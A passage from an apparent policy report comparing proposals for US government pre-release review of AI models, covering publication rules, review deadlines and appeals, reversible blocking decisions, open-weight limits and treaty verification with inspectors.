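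Fixed publication rules could accompany any of these designs. The coalition that asked for the secret framework's publication in September also wanted officials to develop it openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). De Mooy would go further by giving every review a deadline, a written decision from a short list of outcomes, and an appeal to another authority. Officials who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

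De Mooy's plan, like OpenAI's, would allow a release when the review period ran out, but officials could still use a specific legal power to prevent it. Under Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, decisions to block or release a model would be temporary and reversible. That would work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight one.

None of these national designs would be enough for treaty verification, because Chinese officials would still want their own inspectors or a joint body. Either would have access only to the models and test results covered by the treaty. CAISI's staff could help design the tests and train the inspectors, while different staff in a different building worked on the flaw in the login software.
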